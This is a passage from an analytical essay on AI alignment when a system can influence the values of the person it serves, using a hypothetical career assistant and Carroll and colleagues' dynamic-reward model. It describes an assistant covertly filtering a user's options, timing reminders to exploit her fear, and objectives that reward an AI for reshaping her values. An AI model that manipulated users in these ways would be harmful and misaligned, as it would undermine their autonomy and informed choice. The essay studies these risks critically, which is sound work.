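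Later work has mostly chosen among these parts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a legal framework based on incentives, intent and covertness, but warns that covertness is only a proxy because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system can inherit an intention from its designer, and considers foreseeable harm as an alternative test, as in negligence law. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. It cites an experiment in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in everyday advice conversations. This definition would cover an assistant that quietly favoured its owner's income insurance, but not one that openly aimed to serve Ana and had misread her.

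The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to classify harmful influence that nobody intended. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keep it and deny that software manipulates, or use the word in a looser sense. We could also blame designers who took too little care to keep their system from influencing people in manipulative ways. This last option is the most useful for someone building an assistant, because it doesn't require them to determine whether an algorithm has intentions. They can instead ask whether they could have foreseen that Ana's shortlist would hide contract work from her, and whether they checked.

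### Change that a person directs herself

While the accounts of manipulation describe how influence goes wrong, the researcher Nora Ammann starts from value changes that go right. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* briefly sets out her argument that whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever the person ends up valuing. The change is more legitimate the more the person directs the process and the better able they are to slow, stop or redirect it.

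Three imaginary people who come to love jazz illustrate the difference. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley watches whatever a video service recommends, including a lot of jazz, and is obsessed within weeks. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't. Finley's has features of both, because nobody forced it, but Finley never set out to explore jazz and the service had commercial reasons to keep recommending the videos. Ana could be like Daniel if she took one small contract to find out whether she liked working for herself. If she just keeps picking from the assistant's shortlists, she is closer to Finley.

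Ammann adds that blocking legitimate changes in values is also wrong. A society that kept people from pursuits that might lead them to value new things would be oppressive, even if it left their present values intact. Software could unintentionally have a similar effect. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that stating a value explicitly, especially as a number, narrows what people notice. Students who care about their grade average may stop noticing whether they are curious. A 2 for independence in Ana's profile might similarly narrow what her assistant shows her, giving her fewer chances to discover that she wants something else. Definitions of manipulation tend to miss this because nothing about her has to change. An assistant that kept serving the values Ana had in January could therefore still wrong her.

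One reader of Ammann's longer argument objected that people take on the values of each new social group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that this is usually fine. If legitimacy required deliberate self-direction, many of everyone's values would be suspect. Ammann would presumably answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that a group of friends is usually easier to leave than a cult.

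The same reader tried to draw the line at consent but couldn't settle where it fell. Antidepressants can change what people care about, and depressed people may have good reason to take them. But someone can consent without knowing what a drug will do. Or a man might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent more like a murderer and more likely to take the next pill. He agrees at every step, but his earlier self would be horrified by the person he becomes. This is the most serious objection for the loop between a reading and a person. Ana, too, could agree to every small step, and being able to stop protects her only while she still has a reason to want to.

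Another reader held that our ultimate values should never change, only our views about how to serve them. Perhaps Ana ultimately wants to be beholden to nobody, and employment and freelancing are both means to that. But the reader conceded that real people don't separate ends from means so cleanly, so the proposal is of little help to an assistant dealing with Ana now. A third reader suggested that some good changes, like crossing a hanging bridge, can't safely be stopped halfway. This reader asked why anyone should object to such a change if the person approves of it now and would approve with more knowledge. Ammann found this appealing but doubted that there is a single better-informed self whose approval anyone could consult.

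Ammann presents her account as a starting point. Its most useful part is the ability to change course, because a builder can check for it. In Ana's case, the builder can test whether she can see what the assistant assumes about her, turn off those assumptions and get the missing jobs back.

### When the judge is a product of the loop

If Ana thinks it over in December and approves of putting security first, her approval is *reflective endorsement*. It then seems presumptuous for anyone else to object, but her approval may not settle the matter, because the assistant has had a year to influence the standards by which she judges.

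Everyone's standards are shaped by outside influences, so influence alone can't discredit a person's approval. Ana got her standards from her parents, her schooling and her first job, and nobody thinks this makes her approval worthless. Her approval stops being good evidence if she would have approved whatever the assistant had said. For the same reason, rejection is more informative than approval when the influence pushed towards approval. The regret of people who disowned the messages Claude wrote for them is therefore more informative than a satisfied user's contentment.

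One fix is to ask Ana in January, before the assistant has influenced her, so that her approval can't be a product of that influence. But people are often poor judges of values they don't have yet. Before his weeks of listening, Daniel might have said that a life spent at jazz concerts sounded dreadful. Letting the earlier self veto changes would prevent much of the legitimate change that Ammann wants to protect. And if Ana's ranking is unsettled in January, she can't yet judge the outcome. Prior approval works better when it covers kinds of influence rather than outcomes. In January, Ana can sensibly allow the assistant to comment on her values but forbid it to filter her options.

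Ana could instead judge the process afterwards, once someone has told her everything the assistant said, withheld and rearranged. She could then approve of how she changed but dislike the result, or the reverse. A person who learns that friends posted articles to steer her away from drinking may well object to that and still be glad she stopped. But judgements about the process can shift too. After a year of good advice about pensions, Ana may think it sensible for the assistant to choose which careers she hears about. It would be safer to judge the process by the standards she set in January, and to update them only after she has considered the change away from the assistant, perhaps with her partner.

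A better repair is for the assistant to present the rival reading before recording that Ana puts security first. It would make the strongest case for independence, using the same four decisions about her mortgage, pension and career. If she still chooses security, she has at least endorsed it after hearing the alternative. If she agrees with whichever reading comes first, the order is determining her answer. A single conversation can't show this, since Ana can hear only one reading first, but trying both orders on many similar people could. The assistant would still write both cases and might make one of them weak. Researchers haven't tested this procedure on readings of people's values, but in the Swedish experiments, explaining a false answer seemed to make it persist, which suggests that Ana should also try to argue for both sides herself.

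Even with these repairs, Ana's viewpoint is still subject to influence, as everyone's is. But if her ranking was unsettled, hearing the rival interpretation at least lets her consider both before deciding. In that case, the assistant should record her answer as a decision.

### What psychoanalysts learned about "yes"

Psychoanalysts faced this problem a century ago. An analyst would piece together an account of a patient's forgotten childhood, offer it to the patient and then have to interpret the reply. Sigmund Freud's 1937 paper "Constructions in Analysis" begins with a critic's complaint that analysts take a patient's agreement as confirmation and dismiss disagreement as resistance.

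Freud replied that analysts shouldn't take either answer at face value. A patient might say yes to avoid something more painful, and a no often meant only that the account was incomplete. He put more trust in indirect confirmation, such as new memories that completed and extended the account. By that standard, Ana's "yes, security" would mean little by itself, but more if she then remembered turning down a job abroad at 22 because the contract was short.

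In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that this isn't enough. Patients pick up on what their analyst expects, and this can shape their memories and associations as well as their agreement. The new material comes from the same person under the same influence, so it can't independently confirm the interpretation. Ana's memory of the job abroad may be accurate, but she went looking for cautious decisions because the assistant had called her cautious, and she might have found as many bold ones if it had called her bold.

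Freud had earlier offered another defence, which Grünbaum named the Tally Argument. Freud claimed that patients recover only if the analyst's interpretations match something real in them, so lasting recovery is evidence for the interpretations. Grünbaum answered that people also recover without treatment, or after treatments based on different theories. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it treats a contented user as proof that its assistant understood her. Ana's finances might be in excellent order because the assistant is good at mortgages, whether or not it understood what she values.

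In his 1937 paper, Freud also thought that when patients failed to recover a memory, a firm conviction that the analyst's account was true could do them as much good as the memory would have. If so, a false account may help as much as a true one, which ought to worry anyone building such an assistant. The comparison with Ana is limited, because something definite did or didn't happen in a patient's childhood, whereas she may have had no ranking. Agreeing can be a legitimate way for her to make up her mind, but it shouldn't count as confirmation of the assistant's reading. Useful evidence would be what she wrote, said or chose before she heard the reading, or where the assistant couldn't influence her.

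### Tests for Ana's assistant

A builder doesn't have to wait for philosophers to agree on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Barnhill's suggestion that, for many purposes, we can pick out the feature of an influence that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts above suggest five questions:

1. Can Ana easily find out that the assistant is influencing her here, and on the strength of what reading?
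2. Does it show her the reasons and evidence on both sides, including how thin the evidence is?
3. Would the influence still work if she were calm and had no false impressions?
4. Can she stop or reverse it without much cost, and does she keep sight of the other options?
5. Does anyone gain if she goes one way and not the other?

Here is how four versions of Ana's case do on the first four questions.

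| What the assistant does | Can she see the influence? | Does she get both sides? | Does it work without fear or false impressions? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether security matters more to her, or whether money is just what they have talked about | Yes | The question raises both | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her that security matters more and quotes three messages that fit | Yes | No | Partly, since three quotations look like proof | Yes, if it accepts corrections |
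| Mentions her next mortgage payment just after a client offers her work | She sees the remark but maybe not the reason for its timing | No | Perhaps not | Only until the offer lapses |
| Leaves contract work off her shortlist without telling her | No | No | No, she thinks the list is complete | No, she doesn't know there is anything to undo |

The tentative question passes and is the clearest example of clarification among the four. It can still influence her, especially if she has no settled answer, and asking it every week would be nagging. It would also become a leading question if the assistant asked only about security.

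The confident statement is harder to judge. If the assistant believes it and has quoted what it thinks is the relevant evidence, the statement isn't manipulation on Noggle's account, and it hides nothing in Susser and colleagues' sense. But it fails the second question because it leaves out the independence reading, which fits the same messages. The assistant could fix this by adding that reading and admitting that most of their chats were about money.

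The reminder about the mortgage is true and, unlike Jack's remark about the layoffs, relevant, because a freelancer has to be able to pay her mortgage. Whether it is manipulative depends on why the assistant gave it at that moment and what else it said. If Ana had asked for help with the decision, and the assistant had added that her savings would cover six months of payments, the reminder would be good advice. If the assistant had learned that she turns down risky work when she is worried about money, and timed the reminder for that reason, it would be exploiting a weakness. Susser and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the ride-hailing company Uber. They don't count its messages urging drivers to stay on the road as manipulation, but they would worry if Uber secretly timed them to coincide with a driver's bills. The fifth question matters most here, because a company that sells income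 insurance has a motive to make its assistant frighten her.

The undisclosed filter fails the first four questions, though the accounts disagree about whether it is manipulation. For Susser and colleagues, that depends on whether someone meant to hide the filter. For Noggle, it depends on whether the designers thought they were leading Ana astray. Klenk would call it manipulation if the assistant steered her towards salaried work without regard for whether the list showed her any reason to choose it. On Ammann's account, the filter obstructs a change that Ana might have directed herself. A builder should remove it whichever account is right. Ana could approve a filter in advance, but she would need to know what it left out and how to see the rest.

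### What developers and the EU forbid

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's standard. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. This test would catch the reminder that the assistant timed to frighten Ana. It works less well for the filter, because an assistant might be comfortable explaining its shortlist but never do so. The constitution accepts users' reliance on Claude where they would endorse it on reflection, but that endorsement could come from a self that the assistant has helped to shape.

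The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and gives selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as examples. That would cover an assistant that favoured its own political views. But Ana's assistant is pursuing what it takes to be *her* agenda, so the principle doesn't clearly apply. The filter does conceal relevant facts, which suggests that the examples are more useful here than the principle.

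Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the narrowest of the three. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique meets three further conditions. It must aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

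The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, make the ban somewhat broader than the word "purposefully" suggests. They state that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, even if its provider didn't intend it to. They also allow ordinary persuasion, including personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms and on preferences and controls that users can set. An undisclosed filter would have trouble qualifying for that exemption.

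Ana would still struggle to show that the filter broke the law. She would have to show that she would have taken contract work if she had seen it, which is hard when her ranking was unsettled. She would also have to show significant harm, despite her decent salary and growing pension. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about people who lose years to scrolling, a few minutes at a time. If Ana loses anything this way, it is the chance to find out whether she wanted to work for herself, and it would be hard to persuade a court to put a value on that.

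## Choosing a target when serving people changes what they value

An assistant that never manipulates Ana will still change her a little, because questions, advice and job lists all influence people. Its builder therefore has to decide which of her standards it should meet, the earlier or the later ones. Ana may rate independence 5 in January and 3 in December, and she may judge the year differently by her January values than by her December ones. The assistant also has some influence over what she values in December.

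### A model in which the AI can change the judge

Researchers usually describe the task of an AI system that learns from rewards as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action. A fixed formula assigns a reward, and the world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward formula change as well. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* has five parts:

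⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩.

*S* is the set of possible states of the world, and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of possible states of the person's mind, including anything that affects her judgements, such as her values, beliefs and mood. *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*) is the reward that a person in mental state *θ* would give to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s*′. *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*) is the probability of each combination of next world and next mental state. Since this probability depends on *a*, the AI's actions can change the standard by which the person judges its later actions.

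In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He scores it −100 whenever it shows him one and 10 whenever it leaves him alone. Seeing the theories turns him into a believer, who scores it 100 for showing him more and −100 for leaving him alone. No policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by both his original standards and his new ones. Carroll and colleagues call such cases *normatively ambiguous*.

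They define a person's reward formula, *θ*, as whatever the best available learning method would infer about how that person currently judges each action, so *θ* is itself an interpretation. To isolate the question of which values to serve, they assume that the system knows every possible *θ* and how each of its actions would change the person's *θ*. The difficulties below would therefore remain even for an assistant that never misread anyone.

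### Eight ways to judge Ana's year

Suppose Ana's assistant can follow one of three policies for a year. Under inaction, it stays out of her career. Under policy A, it helps her find a salaried job with flexible hours and leaves her values alone. Under policy B, it keeps telling her that security matters most to her until she agrees, and then helps her into a very safe job with a large pension. The table shows how much a year under each policy is worth by her current values and by the values that policy B would give her.

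| Policy | Worth by her present values | Worth by the changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 5 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the system. With the *initial-reward* objective, the system scores the whole year by the values Ana starts with, so it picks A, which scores 6, over B, which scores 3. With the *final-reward* objective, it uses the values she ends with. A leaves her values unchanged and still scores 6, but B changes them and scores 9 by the new values, so the system picks B.

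The *real-time* objective scores each moment by the values Ana has at that moment. Suppose the worth of each policy is spread evenly over the year, and B changes her values after a fraction *f* of the year. B is then worth 3*f* + 9(1 − *f*) = 9 − 6*f*, which is more than 6 if *f* is below 1/2. A real-time system would therefore choose B if it could change her values before July.

This objective rewards the AI for making people easier to satisfy, though it sounds humane because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. Over two steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, which is less than the 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two mental states and an irreversible change. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will always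 make the change if the changed person would give a higher average reward than the AI could ever get from the unchanged one.

The objective can even lead a system to influence a person whose original and influenced selves would both rather be left alone. In another of their examples, the original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. A real-time system influences the person anyway, because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

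Final reward gives the AI still more freedom, because the original self's values don't count at all. Converting Bob is optimal even if the system plans only one step ahead. The objective resembles the usual way of training chatbots with human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them. Such training can reward flattery or an authoritative tone if these persuade the reader before the comparison.

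A system that optimizes initial reward ignores a person's future values, but it still has a reason to influence them by stopping them from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a human player at first cares only about delivering finished dishes, and comes to enjoy any task more by doing it. A robot that serves the player's initial tastes may block the player from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise the team's score, because a player who handled onions might start to like doing so.

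An initial-reward system can also push people away from the values it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. By his initial values, the AI should encourage him to take up poetry and keep him at it, even though he rates this life −10 at every step once he is living it.

A *myopic* system looks only one step ahead, so it can't plan a slow campaign to change someone. It will still serve clickbait, which gets clicks at once but loses the user's trust later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Around 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on each video's predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system can make it behave as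 if it were planning the whole session.

The remaining four objectives either compare Ana with who she would have been without the AI, pick one set of values as the right one, or give every possible version of her a veto.

| Objective | Whose values judge the year | Choice for Ana | Influence it can reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Ana's at each moment | B, if the change comes early | Making her easier to satisfy |
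| Final | Ana's at the end | B | Almost anything that leaves her content |
| Initial | Ana's at the start | A | Keeping her from changing her mind |
| Myopic | Ana's now, one step ahead | A | Tricks that work at once |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | A, if she would have stayed the same | Whatever that other Ana would want |
| Constrained real-time | Ana's at each moment, but the AI may not alter their course | A | None |
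| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | A or B | Whatever those values favour |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Ana's, each with a veto | A | Only what every one of them accepts |

Several of these objectives compare scores given by different selves. The final-reward objective selects B because the changed Ana's 9 is more than the present Ana's 6, but the changed Ana may simply use bigger numbers. If all her scores were halved, she would still prefer B to A, by 4.5 to 2.5, but the objective would select A, because 4.5 is less than 6. A builder who uses this objective needs a reason to think a point means the same to both Anas. Initial reward and ParetoUD avoid the problem because they only compare scores given by the same self.

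### Why the every-self rule always permits inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow good influence without first having to define it. They call a policy *π* unambiguously desirable if every self does at least as well under it as under inaction, *π*₀:

EU(*π*; *θ*) ≥ EU(*π*₀; *θ*) for every *θ* in Θ,

where EU is the total reward that a self with mental state *θ* would expect to give. From the policies that pass, the rule then takes one that no other passing policy could improve on for one self without doing worse by another.

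Policy A passes, since 6 is at least 5 and 5 is at least 4. Policy B fails because it gives the present Ana 3 when inaction would have given her 5, and the changed Ana's 9 cannot make up for this. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself. Kanwal and Tran explain this by saying that inaction leaves a person's preferences unchanged, but inaction would pass even if Ana's values changed completely in a year without the assistant.

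The rule can also lead an AI to act. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all think either is better than staying stuck. An AI that follows the rule will therefore encourage one of the two, though the rule doesn't determine which.

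Such agreement may be rare in practice. Θ contains every mental state that some policy could produce, including those that only a dreadful policy would. Suppose an assistant could, by months of indoctrination, turn Ana into someone who despises all career advice. Although nobody intends to do this, the possibility alone gives that version of Ana a veto over policy A. Excluding her seems sensible, but it requires deciding which selves deserve a vote, the kind of judgement the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

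### The same numbers with a better-informed Ana

Now suppose policy B works differently. The assistant suggests that Ana spend a few weeks working alongside a friend who freelances, and she agrees. She finds that she hates looking for clients and misses having colleagues. She comes to value security more and takes the same safe job. The year is again worth 3 by her old values and 9 by her new ones, so all eight objectives yield the same results as before, except that a designer might now privilege the new values. The every-self rule still rejects B, but this time that looks wrong, because it keeps Ana from learning something that matters to her choice.

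Carroll and colleagues make the same point with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer could nudge her into exercising. She would resent the nudge now but be glad of it once she had more energy. They give this case the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the numbers would have to treat both cases the same way.

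One reply is that the second version of B corrected a belief and left Ana's values alone. On this view, she always wanted agreeable work but had a false picture of freelancing, so a designer should correct her original 3 before comparing anything. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count a change of belief as a change in what someone wants, but they think the two are very hard to separate in practice. During her weeks with her friend, Ana learned a fact about how much of the job is looking for clients. She also learned how much she minds doing it, which may have been unsettled until then.

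The second version is acceptable because of how Ana changed, which accounts of legitimate change also emphasize. A designer could include that history in the model, for example by making the reward depend on whether she agreed to the experiment. But if the assistant decides which changes count as better informed, it will be judging its own influence. This is a reason to look for a target that the assistant can't affect.

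### The values Ana would have had without the assistant

One option is the *natural-shifts* objective, which judges each moment by the values Ana would probably have had at that moment if the assistant had never acted. Unlike initial reward, it allows for her values to develop over time, and it doesn't count values she holds only because the assistant changed her.

Let *p* be the probability that Ana would have put security first this year even without the assistant. Policy A is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 6 − *p*, and policy B is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 3 + 6*p*. B is worth more if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. An assistant that estimates *p* at 50% will therefore influence Ana until she values security, while one that estimates it at 35% will leave her values alone.

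Nobody can observe *p*, because the year without the assistant never happened. The assistant has to predict it from what it knows about Ana, including months of chats in which she sounds more security-minded because of its own remarks. Those chats raise its estimate of *p*, and the higher estimate then justifies more of the same remarks. The assistant's influence on Ana therefore affects its estimate of the target, even though the target was supposed to be independent of that influence. It would help to use only evidence from before Ana had the assistant, or from similar people who don't use one, though that evidence is less informative about how her own year would have gone.

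The constrained real-time objective is stricter, allowing the AI to act only in ways that let her values develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. This rules out harmful influence by ruling out all influence, including her weeks with her friend. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective.

Even "inaction" needs a definition, because there are several ways to do nothing special. If Ana asks for job openings, the assistant could refuse to answer, list every opening in random order, or do what an ordinary search engine does, and each would affect her differently. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for some systems, but a human tutor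 for an educational one. Following this approach, a builder could compare Ana's assistant with a good careers adviser, who might well suggest a few weeks with a freelancer.

Kanwal and Tran also warn that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's life is already heading somewhere harmful, as with addiction. Without the assistant, Ana's employer, her partner and advertisements would still influence her, and nobody chose these influences for her benefit. If her ranking of security and independence is unsettled, it might depend on which colleague she happened to have lunch with. Knowing where she would have ended up shows how much the assistant changed her, but not that she should have ended up there.

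### The values of an idealised Ana

A second candidate is what Ana would value if she were wiser. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a target of this kind for humanity as a whole. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the people they wished they were, and act on the wishes that converge. The LessWrong Wiki article of the same name explains the basic idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond but asks for the wrong box. Someone who knows where the diamond is would help him more by giving him the other box.

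An ideal interpreter describes the actual Ana, whereas an idealised Ana is a changed person who may want things the actual Ana doesn't want at all. An interpretivist can believe in the ideal interpreter without giving the idealised Ana any authority.

Fred's case is easy because he has a definite goal and a mistaken belief about how to reach it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that idealisation mostly consists of resolving conflicts between the things people want for their own sake, and that information alone can't do this. Ana might still be torn even if she knew every fact about mortgages, freelancing and her own history.

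Someone therefore has to choose a procedure for idealising her, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing it. A person with "full information" would need a mind so much larger than a human one that the actual person might find her idealised self's wishes incomprehensible. The order in which she learns things may also matter. Even if Ana eventually hears from all the same freelancers, she may end up wanting different things depending on whether she hears first from the happy ones or the bankrupt ones.

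Ana could choose the procedure herself, but she may be as divided about how to reflect as about what to value, and her present ideas about reflection may be mistaken. Letting the idealised Ana choose is circular, because many procedures, including bad ones, would produce an Ana who approves of them. Someone brainwashed into fanaticism, for example, may well say that the brainwashing showed her the truth. Another round of reflection could check the result, but that round would need checking too.

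Carlsmith concludes that a person can't treat an idealised self as an authority that already has the answer, and must partly create herself by choosing. This view suits someone whose ranking is unsettled. Idealised selves can still be good advisers. If nearly every plausible way of informing Ana would lead her to pay off the mortgage, the assistant has a decent reason to help her do it. Yudkowsky, as quoted on the LessWrong Wiki, says that where extrapolation leads to several different results, the AI should keep the options open and not try to decide for itself.

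Idealisation also requires an assistant to interpret Ana at the start. Nobody can put her into the ideal state and ask her, so the assistant has to predict what she would say, starting from its current interpretation of her. If it starts from a score of 2 for independence, it will probably imagine a wise Ana who cares a lot about pensions. If it then tells her that her wiser self would choose security, she will find this harder to dismiss than an ordinary remark, because disagreeing would seem to show that she isn't wise yet. If she agrees, her agreement will become part of the evidence for the next extrapolation.

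A designer could state the right values directly instead of extrapolating them, as with *E* in the DeepMind model. Carroll and colleagues put both approaches under their *privileged-reward* objective. Stating the values directly prevents the loop because Ana can't influence the target, but it replaces her judgement with the designer's.

### Counting past and future selves

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats a person whose values may change as deciding on behalf of all her past, present and future selves, without singling out one as the right one. In a simple version, an outcome's worth is the weighted sum of its worth to each self who would exist if it happened.

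If Ana's selves with the old values have a total weight of *w*, policy B is worth 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*. Policy A is worth 6 whatever the weights, because under A all her selves have the old values. B is worth more if *w* is below 1/2. The real-time objective has to weight each self by how long she lasts, but this sum doesn't. It could also count a younger Ana who longed to be free of employers, which would make *w* larger.

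The approach fits how people think about some large decisions. Someone deciding whether to have children might reasonably give weight both to the person she is and to the parent she would become. The approach also gives no single self a veto, so it could allow the weeks with the freelancer. But the formula doesn't specify the weights, and moving *w* from 0.45 to 0.55 reverses the answer. It also requires the selves' scores to be comparable, which was the difficulty with final reward.

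A further problem arises when an AI system chooses for the person. Ana can't easily create future selves who are delighted with everything, but an assistant might learn to. Suppose the old values get 90% of the weight, and the assistant can make the changed Ana give the safe job a score of *X*. B then wins if 0.9 × 3 + 0.1*X* is more than 6, which requires *X* to be above 33. Capping the scores would prevent this, but the assistant would still gain by raising the changed Ana's score to the cap. The assistant also has to predict the future selves' scores from its reading of the present Ana, because those selves don't exist yet.

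### Limits on how values may change

The targets so far try to find the right judge. Kanwal and Tran put the emphasis on how a person's preferences develop, an approach they call *Constructive Alignment*. The system aims at the person's well-being over time, as well as it can estimate it, but it may only use policies that satisfy five constraints:

1. *Inner coherence.* Conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a limit when added up over time.
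2. *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, the person is not too dissatisfied with how things went.
3. *Bounded influence.* The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy.
4. *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that shape the person's preferences do not grow on average.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps her options open.

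The list is sensible, and some constraints rule out behavior that others allow. For example, an assistant that frightened Ana with false stories about freelancers might satisfy the second constraint, since she could end the year grateful, but it would break the fourth.

Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict or distance, where to set the limits, which baseline to use or how to estimate factual error. They call these open research questions and don't claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones. So a builder can't yet use the scheme to decide whether policy B is admissible. The scheme would forbid Ana's weeks with her friend under a strict limit on influence and a baseline of doing nothing, but it might allow them if the baseline were a careers adviser.

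The formula for bounded influence also needs repair. Kanwal and Tran write Δ(*t*) for the distance at time *t* between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline. They then require that

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step.

They describe the second condition as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(*t*) is the whole distance from the baseline, so the condition limits how far Ana moves, not how fast. The first condition penalises her for staying changed. If she settles one point from the baseline, she uses one unit of *B* every month, so a budget of 12 allows the change for only a year, however good it was. Adding up how much the distance changes from month to month would be closer to what they describe.

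Using expected preferences also hides some influence. Suppose a remark is equally likely to move Ana from 5 to 4 or, if she takes offence, from 5 to 6. Her expected preference is still 5, so the formula detects no influence, although the remark is certain to change her preference.

The loop can still act through four of the five constraints, and the fifth is only partly protected against it. Inner coherence rewards an assistant for resolving Ana's inner conflict in whichever direction is easiest. Reflective endorsement relies on her verdict at the end of the year, which the loop may have shaped. Bounded influence requires the assistant to estimate her current values and the values she would have had under the baseline. Empowerment seems safer, because an assistant can keep contract work on her list without knowing how much she wants it. But this protection weakens as the assistant becomes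 more confident about what she wants, and the loop tends to raise that confidence.

Epistemic integrity depends least on interpreting her values, because someone can check what freelancers in her trade earn, or how often she has mentioned her mortgage, without deciding what matters to her. The constraint could also cover her beliefs about her own past. If her ranking was unsettled in January, she would be factually wrong to believe that she had always put security first. The assistant still has to interpret what she believes, but it can often ask her and compare her answer with a record.

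### Whether a moving target is still a target

Großmann argued in November 2026 that difficulties like these undermine the idea of alignment itself. If people call a system misaligned whenever its results turn out badly, they can always say afterwards that the results were unintended, and no test could show otherwise. He therefore wants the target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what someone could have known at the time. But human values conflict, are hard to infer and change over time, and AI systems may help to change them. His example is people coming to accept more independent action by AI because they have grown used to it. He concludes that human values don't provide the single, stable target that alignment needs.

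The premises are plausible, and the eight objectives show how much can depend on the choice of target. The conclusion goes too far if it means that a changing target can't be well defined. Carroll and colleagues prove that once a designer has chosen how to score whole histories, including how the person's values changed along the way, the designer can rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed reward. This works by treating the history so far as part of the state of the world. So alignment to Ana's changing values is well defined once someone has chosen how to score her year. Nobody has found a way to make that choice without a moral judgement, and the cases of Bob and Diana suggest that the mathematics won't supply one.

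Großmann considers a reply along these lines. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process, which can stay the same while its results change. The idea goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020), which argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than the true principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares such a process to democratic deliberation.

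Großmann answers that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can agree that both sides should be heard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats fair procedures as a way to settle whose objectives an AI should serve, but argues that agreeing on a procedure leaves the other sources of misalignment in place. An assistant could follow a procedure everyone accepts and still misread Ana or accidentally filter her evidence.

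The reply also changes when the parties are one person's past and future selves, because they can't argue with each other as citizens can. By December, the assistant may have the only record of what Ana said in January. If the process relies on the assistant to speak for whichever Ana is absent, it is fair only to the extent that the assistant interprets her accurately.

Still, the reply rests on a useful distinction. A target with *fixed content* lists the values themselves, such as "independence, 5 out of 6". A *fixed rule* is a method for finding out what to do, and its results can change when Ana does. A builder can write down a fixed rule before the assistant starts, which meets Großmann's demand for a target set in advance without holding Ana to the values she had in January.

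A fixed rule can still be unsafe if the assistant can affect the answer it gives. "Do whatever she now says she wants" and final reward are both fixed rules, but the assistant can influence everything they depend on. In 2004, Yudkowsky even allowed humanity's extrapolated wishes to change the procedure that extrapolated them.

| Target | Fixed content or fixed rule? | What someone has to know about Ana | How the loop can get in |
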